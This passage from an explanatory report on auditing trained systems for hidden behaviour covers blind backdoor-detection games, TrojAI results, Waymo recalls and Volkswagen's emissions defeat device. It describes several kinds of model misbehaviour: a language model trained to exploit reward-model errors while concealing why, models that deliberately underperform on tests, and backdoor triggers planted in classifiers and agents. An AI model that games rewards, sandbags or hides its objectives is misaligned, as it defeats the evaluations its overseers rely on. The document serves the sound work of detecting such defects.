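| Integrated gradients, removing important pixels | none | 8 of 15 pairs |
| FGSM | none | 82% of 50 pairs |
| FGSM | truck hint | 100% of 50 pairs |

Only FGSM clearly beat guessing. Guessing would get at least 11 of 15 pairs right about 6 percent of the time and at least 9 right about 30 percent of the time, but at least 41 of 50 right only about three times in a million. Balappanawar and colleagues also seem to have chosen the decision rules for model comparison and integrated gradients after seeing which ones matched the answers, which makes those scores even less convincing.

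FGSM identified the bad network but not its trigger, so an auditor would have known which network to reject without knowing what it would do. The altered images had no visible pattern resembling a triangle in the corner, and limiting the changes to the red channel left the accuracy at 82 percent.

The attack probably worked because relabelling a fifth of the training photographs also changed the network's response to ordinary photographs. It would fail on the example controller if a saboteur wrote the box into the finished policy. The good and bad controllers would then have equal totals unless a step landed in the box or on its ramp.

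In another round, only the good network had extra training to resist adversarial attacks. FGSM again identified the bad network every time, but the test was easy because the attack directly measured the property that distinguished the two.

The remaining rounds used language models. The blue team extracted hidden instructions from one model without hints, but otherwise it generally needed to know roughly which subject to ask about. For example, requests for stories about people with cancer helped expose a model trained to promise cures for incurable diseases. In that round, the red team had also accidentally left extra layers in only one of the two models, which is the kind of clue a fair trial has to avoid.

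### A language model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game with four teams and one model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train language models to get high scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement. The red team made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. It taught the language model about all 52, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to reveal why. The language model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

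The blue teams first investigated freely. They then received one example of the model's odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one team without it failed.

The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values into features that are easier to interpret, and searched the features that activated when it prompted the model with text about an AI with worrying behaviors. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for similar text worked as well. However, *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

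With only four teams, the effect of data access is uncertain. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The game also didn't include a model without a planted defect, so it can't be used to estimate how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

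Much of this doesn't apply to controllers. An auditor can't ask a speed controller about its motives, and its training records contain no written explanation of a defect. Searching the training data could still help if a saboteur had planted the box through poisoned examples, which might show full braking with a large gap and a low closing speed. It wouldn't help if the saboteur had edited the parameters directly.

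Blind audits can also fail when the set includes harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Jordan and Joseph report that a blue team correctly classified only one of five language models. Some of the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and others were benign decoys.

### The TrojAI program

TrojAI was a much larger trial, run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and dealt with backdoors, which IARPA called trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models in its test collections, about half of them with planted backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and reinforcement-learning agents.

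In each round, research teams received some labelled models and wrote programs to detect backdoors. NIST ran the programs on withheld models, using machines with no network connection, so the teams could not examine these models by hand. A team could still gradually tune its detector to them by submitting new versions and watching the scores, so NIST kept another set of models to check for this.

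Testing on the withheld models revealed detectors that had overfit to the labelled ones. In one image round, a team made three successive submissions that did very well on the released models but poorly on the withheld ones. Its next submission did worse on the released models and better on the withheld ones.

The scoring also affected what the teams built. Early rounds penalized a detector by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If a detector gave a clean model a 99.9 percent chance of being poisoned, the penalty was 6.9 points, compared with 2.3 at 90 percent. In one round, the submission with the best score under this rule gave only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92, although another submission from the same team was better at separating poisoned models from clean ones. The program later switched to AUROC, which measures only that separation.

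### TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents

Four rounds, with a total of 1,912 models, used reinforcement-learning agents. In the simplest, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The trigger multiplied the agent's observations by one number and added another, which made the agent head for the lava. Later rounds used triggers that could appear in the agent's surroundings without anyone tampering with its sensors. The table gives each round's highest team average, calculated only from detectors that met a minimum standard.

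| Round | Agent's task | Trigger | Withheld test agents | Best team's average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | reach a goal and avoid lava | five lava squares in a cross | 296 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory, 2024 | find an object seen earlier | a pattern of wall colors | 48 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium, 2024 | drive to a target and avoid an obstacle | other objects flanking or following the robot | 80 | 0.999 |

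Safety Gymnasium is much closer to a control problem than the image and language games of 2025. The agent received distance readings from all directions and drove a simulated robot's left and right wheels. When the other objects were in certain positions around it, the agent drove at the obstacle instead of the target. Detectors from four teams met the minimum standard, with an average AUROC of 0.950.

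Some agents were harder to classify than these averages suggest. In the Colorful Memory round, 12 of the 17 detectors analyzed misclassified one agent with a particular color pattern. Detection was also less accurate for agents that performed their tasks well. In Safety Gymnasium, accuracy was 94 percent for agents with a success rate below 98.5 percent in one of the test environments, and 84 percent for the rest.

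For Safety Gymnasium, the teams could study 80 labelled agents trained for the same task, an advantage that an auditor of a single controller would lack. Reese and colleagues found that methods based on weight statistics work best on small networks when such a reference set is available. An auditor could train a set of clean and poisoned controllers, but would have to guess what kind of trigger to plant.

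The test sets are also too small to show that false alarms are rare. If half of the 80 test agents were clean, a detector that flagged none of those 40 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. If one controller in 1,000 contained a backdoor, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms for each backdoored controller.

### Unfamiliar triggers

Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image rounds and ran each on models from the other two rounds, where many did poorly. One team's detectors did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors did better on models from earlier rounds, but none of its third-round submissions did well on the fourth round's models. The test covered only image classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the high scores on reinforcement-learning agents would stay high if the trigger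 changed.

Detection can also fail when the trigger is of a familiar type but works less reliably. In one language-model round, the red team used only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time, and the best detectors from four teams each had a perfect AUROC of 1. When Reese and colleagues then tested the detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5, no better than guessing. In a question-answering round, however, the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

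In the last language-model round, the trigger changed the meaning of the model's response instead of producing a fixed phrase, for instance by adding an advertisement to a correct answer. Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6.

The next table compares the main trials. For the image pairs, the share of correct choices is similar to an AUROC, because both measure how often the bad model gets the more suspicious score.

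| Trial | Model type | What the auditors knew | Access | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balappanawar and colleagues, FGSM | image classifiers | one network in each pair was bad | parameters and clean images | 82% of pairs |
| Balappanawar and colleagues, FGSM with hint | image classifiers | also that trucks were overrepresented | parameters and clean images | 100% of pairs |
| Anthropic, three teams | one language model | something was wrong, then one example | model and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
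| Anthropic, fourth team | the same language model | the same | model without training data | 0 of 1 team |
| Reese and colleagues, Safety Gymnasium | driving agents | 80 labelled agents for the same task | parameters | AUROC 0.999 for the best team |
| Reese and colleagues, last language-model round | language models | 11 example models | parameters | AUROC below 0.6 |

Anthropic's teams succeeded only if they explained the behavior. Balappanawar and colleagues also wanted their blue team to work out what the bad network did, but the percentages measure only how often it picked the right network. TrojAI's detectors only had to give the probability that a model contained a backdoor, so a high score doesn't mean an auditor would learn which conditions to avoid.

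### How planted defects differ from unplanned ones

A red team has to confirm that its planted behavior works, so it tends to keep strong, reliable defects. In *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), an agent that played a boxing game counted as successfully poisoned only if it averaged about 50 points normally and less than -50 with the trigger. The finished agent averaged 52 and -63. Unplanned defects aren't screened this way. For example, a controller might brake slightly too hard in some of the conditions its training data missed. The language-model results suggest that less reliable behavior can be harder to detect.

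Planting a defect can also leave traces elsewhere in the network. In an early TrojAI language-model round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The poisoned model had seen the phrase so often in training that it would complete it from the first word, which made the backdoor easy to find. *Diff Mining* cites research arguing that models with narrow additional training are unrealistically easy to detect. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that such training concentrates weight changes in a dominant direction, which helps isolate the planted behavior.

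An auditor can use this concentration only by comparing the model with an earlier version. If someone had added the box to a finished controller, the auditor could find the change immediately by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. But if the defect developed during the original training, there is no clean version to compare against. TrojAI's organizers trained models from scratch where they could, partly because starting from a common model made detection much easier.

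These differences could make the results of trials with planted defects too encouraging, but a skilled red team can also make the trials harder than real audits. Unplanned defects aren't designed to evade detection, and a broad shortcut may affect many more inputs than a carefully hidden box.

Detectors can also mistake clean models for poisoned ones. In nine of TrojAI's first 12 rounds, between 4 and 14 percent of the clean test models were misclassified by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Reese and colleagues suspected that some of these models had learned misleading cues that acted like triggers, but they didn't establish this. In a separate experiment, they used an optimizer to design patches that made traffic-sign classifiers give the wrong answer. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, the rest worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones.

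TrojAI was looking for sabotage, so it counted any alarm on a clean model as an error. In an undirected audit, the same alarm could be a correct discovery of unplanned behavior. Anyone running a trial of such audits would need to examine the flagged clean models before counting those alarms as false.

TrojAI's organizers also tested whether a defect could arise in training without being planted. They set up simple environments that rewarded an agent for behaving well while observed and differently afterwards. Training never produced this behavior by itself, although the organizers could easily plant it with poisoned data.

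Other unplanned defects are easier to reproduce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' simulated mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese because few training mazes distinguished the two goals. A red team could train some agents on such mazes and others on a more varied set, then ask a blue team to find the difference. The red team could score the answers because it would know what the defect was, even though nobody had inserted a trigger.

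## Hidden behaviors found after deployment

Blind trials test whether auditors can find planted defects, but machines in public use also have unplanned ones, and recall documents record how some of these were found. The best-documented recent cases involve robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. A robotaxi's software combines trained networks with engineered parts such as hand-written rules and maps, and Waymo's cars can also get advice from remote staff. Public records rarely show whether a fault was in a network. Waymo left the cause field blank on the forms for its 2025 school-bus recall and its June 2026 freeway recall, although it described the behavior elsewhere on both. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people discover condition-specific behavior than of how networks fail.

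### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and the folding stop sign on its side is out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children getting off. A local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus that month, according to NHPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

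The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason and lists one incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

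The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing a school bus with its stop arm extended by November 24, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office. Cameras on the district's buses record such violations. The district's lawyer wrote that in one case the car passed moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

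On December 10, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which it explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A later software release, dated August 20, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

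The fault came from combining an old feature with a new prediction method, so tests of either one alone might have missed it. The behavior first appeared with the August 2025 release, so the 100 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by July couldn't have exposed it. For the same reason, an audit of one version of a policy may not apply to the next.

Waymo's own field monitoring also detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on September 22 and then continued. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the behavior. They installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The public record doesn't show whether the engineers or the television station prompted this work, but the federal inquiry began with the media report.

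Waymo knew of 12 related citations between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The rate per stopped school bus must have been far higher, since most miles don't include one. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate that rate. It also asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each incident and to provide extra views of the software's perception and planning where video didn't make the behavior clear.

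### Violations after the update

Austin's school district reported five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until November 17. The district's total was 20 in early January, only one more than in late November, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), but schools were closed for part of that time.

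Two more incidents followed on January 12 and 14. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the first. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. It sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

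This looks different from the failure in the recall report. The car stayed where it was until a person gave it the wrong answer. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this unless the tester also simulated mistaken advice. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles, a formal review of whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that a query is not a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since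 March.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished correcting it, and the query opened almost 51 weeks after that. If half the incidents had fallen in each period, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than 80 percent. Adjusting for school holidays would make the drop smaller, and adjusting for growth in driving would make it larger. But the behavior didn't stop, and Waymo's update came without the kind of proof that Kresse and colleagues produced for their repaired cruise controllers.

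### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The table's events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later ones come from Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

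| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
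| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installed new software | Freeway service began to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents in closed lanes | – |
| November 9 | Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 |
| November 10 | A car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 | Also a reason for the ban |

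The first set of measures lasted about a month. The Phoenix cars had passed signs on closed ramps, whereas the Bay Area cars passed between cones from the next lane, so a fix for the first situation might not have covered the second. Waymo wrote in its June report that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The June update was meant to correct both faults. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which doesn't help if the software misses the zone. At least 11 incidents in closed lanes followed in October and November. Waymo's public reports don't show whether these incidents had the same causes, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the update reduced the rate without knowing how many construction zones its cars passed. KataGo's developers had a similar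 problem when they trained it against the ring attack, because small variations of the attack still worked.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, reported no collisions or injuries from them, and said it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had already stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The fault is still in the software, but this restriction prevents the behavior by keeping the cars away from the conditions that trigger it.

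The other recall concerned intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Like a sequential trigger, this failure requires a series of observations, in which the officer appears, signals and disappears from view. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

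The attempt to pass the police raises a different problem, because an auditor would find it hard to write a specification that covered every situation of this kind in advance. The officers were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that human drivers handle such situations by reading other people's intentions, because no direct set of rules covers them.

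### Waymo's safety record

While regulators were investigating these incidents, Waymo was reporting far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82 percent fewer that caused any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer-reviewed. NHPR reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

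None of the school-bus violations Waymo knew of when it filed the recall involved a collision, so they don't appear in its crash rates. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a stopped bus is safe. Twelve passes without a collision can't rule out a collision risk of about one in five, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The crash comparison also covers only surface streets, as Waymo notes on its safety page, so it doesn't measure how the cars perform on freeways.

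Waymo and the regulators also applied different standards. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and the company said its update had made the cars better than people at avoiding this. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep the cars away during pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they obeyed the law, but Waymo declined.

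### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in particular conditions, but engineers had written that behavior by hand. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car drives a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. The engine software ran the emission controls properly during this test but much less on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

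In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary roads with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the nonprofit that commissioned the work, had expected the American versions of these cars to be clean. Both Volkswagens met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within it. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the excess emissions. The researchers, who weren't looking for a hidden switch, found them by measuring in conditions that the test left out and comparing the results with the legal limit.

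Volkswagen's first remedy also failed. The company blamed technical problems and started a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat the tests and said that about 11 million cars worldwide were affected. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, it acknowledged that the update had helped the software recognize a test by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't need to turn when a car is on rollers.

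That year, the computer scientist Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of code extracted from the engine's control unit. The code stored limits on how far a car should have travelled at each moment of an official test. It treated a drive as a test as long as

lower limit at time t ≤ distance travelled by time t ≤ upper limit at time t

The result determined how the engine ran. Contag and colleagues used technical documentation for the control unit to work out what the stored values meant. They then wrote a program to search more than 900 versions of the engine software for the same kind of check.

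Analysts could read the switch because a programmer had written it as a separate step. The limits were in a table, and the result had its own place in memory, so analysts could trace which instructions used it. A trained network could also learn to recognize a test, but its parameters wouldn't have names or documentation. The weights used to recognize the test might also be used for ordinary control, so there might be no separate switch to find.

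However, readable code didn't lead to an early discovery. Volkswagen had sold cars with this software in the United States since the 2009 model year. Outside analysts worked out how the switch operated only after the road measurements gave them a reason to look.

### What recalls leave out

A large fleet can expose behavior that is very rare in tests. Suppose Waymo's cars contained the example box, averaged 30 miles per hour and met all combinations of inputs equally often. At two million miles a week, they would drive about 67,000 hours and enter the box around 380 times each week. Real driving doesn't cover inputs this evenly, but it also includes conditions that no tester thought to include, such as a patrol car weaving across a freeway.

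Somebody still has to recognize the behavior as wrong. Cars that pass a school bus or drive between cones break rules that bystanders know, and the buses in Austin already had cameras to catch human drivers. Volkswagen's excess emissions were invisible without instruments and went undiscovered for years. The example box would cause a brief jolt, which a passenger might never report. Recalls therefore tend to reveal behavior that is easy to see and clearly against a rule. They are poor evidence of how common other hidden behavior is.

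Recalls also don't show how well companies audit their software before releasing it. Suppose one company's tests catch 99 of 100 dangerous behaviors, while another company's software has only one and its tests miss it. Each company would then have one recall. To tell them apart, an outsider would need a record of what each company found and corrected before release, but Waymo's recall reports describe only behavior that reached public roads.
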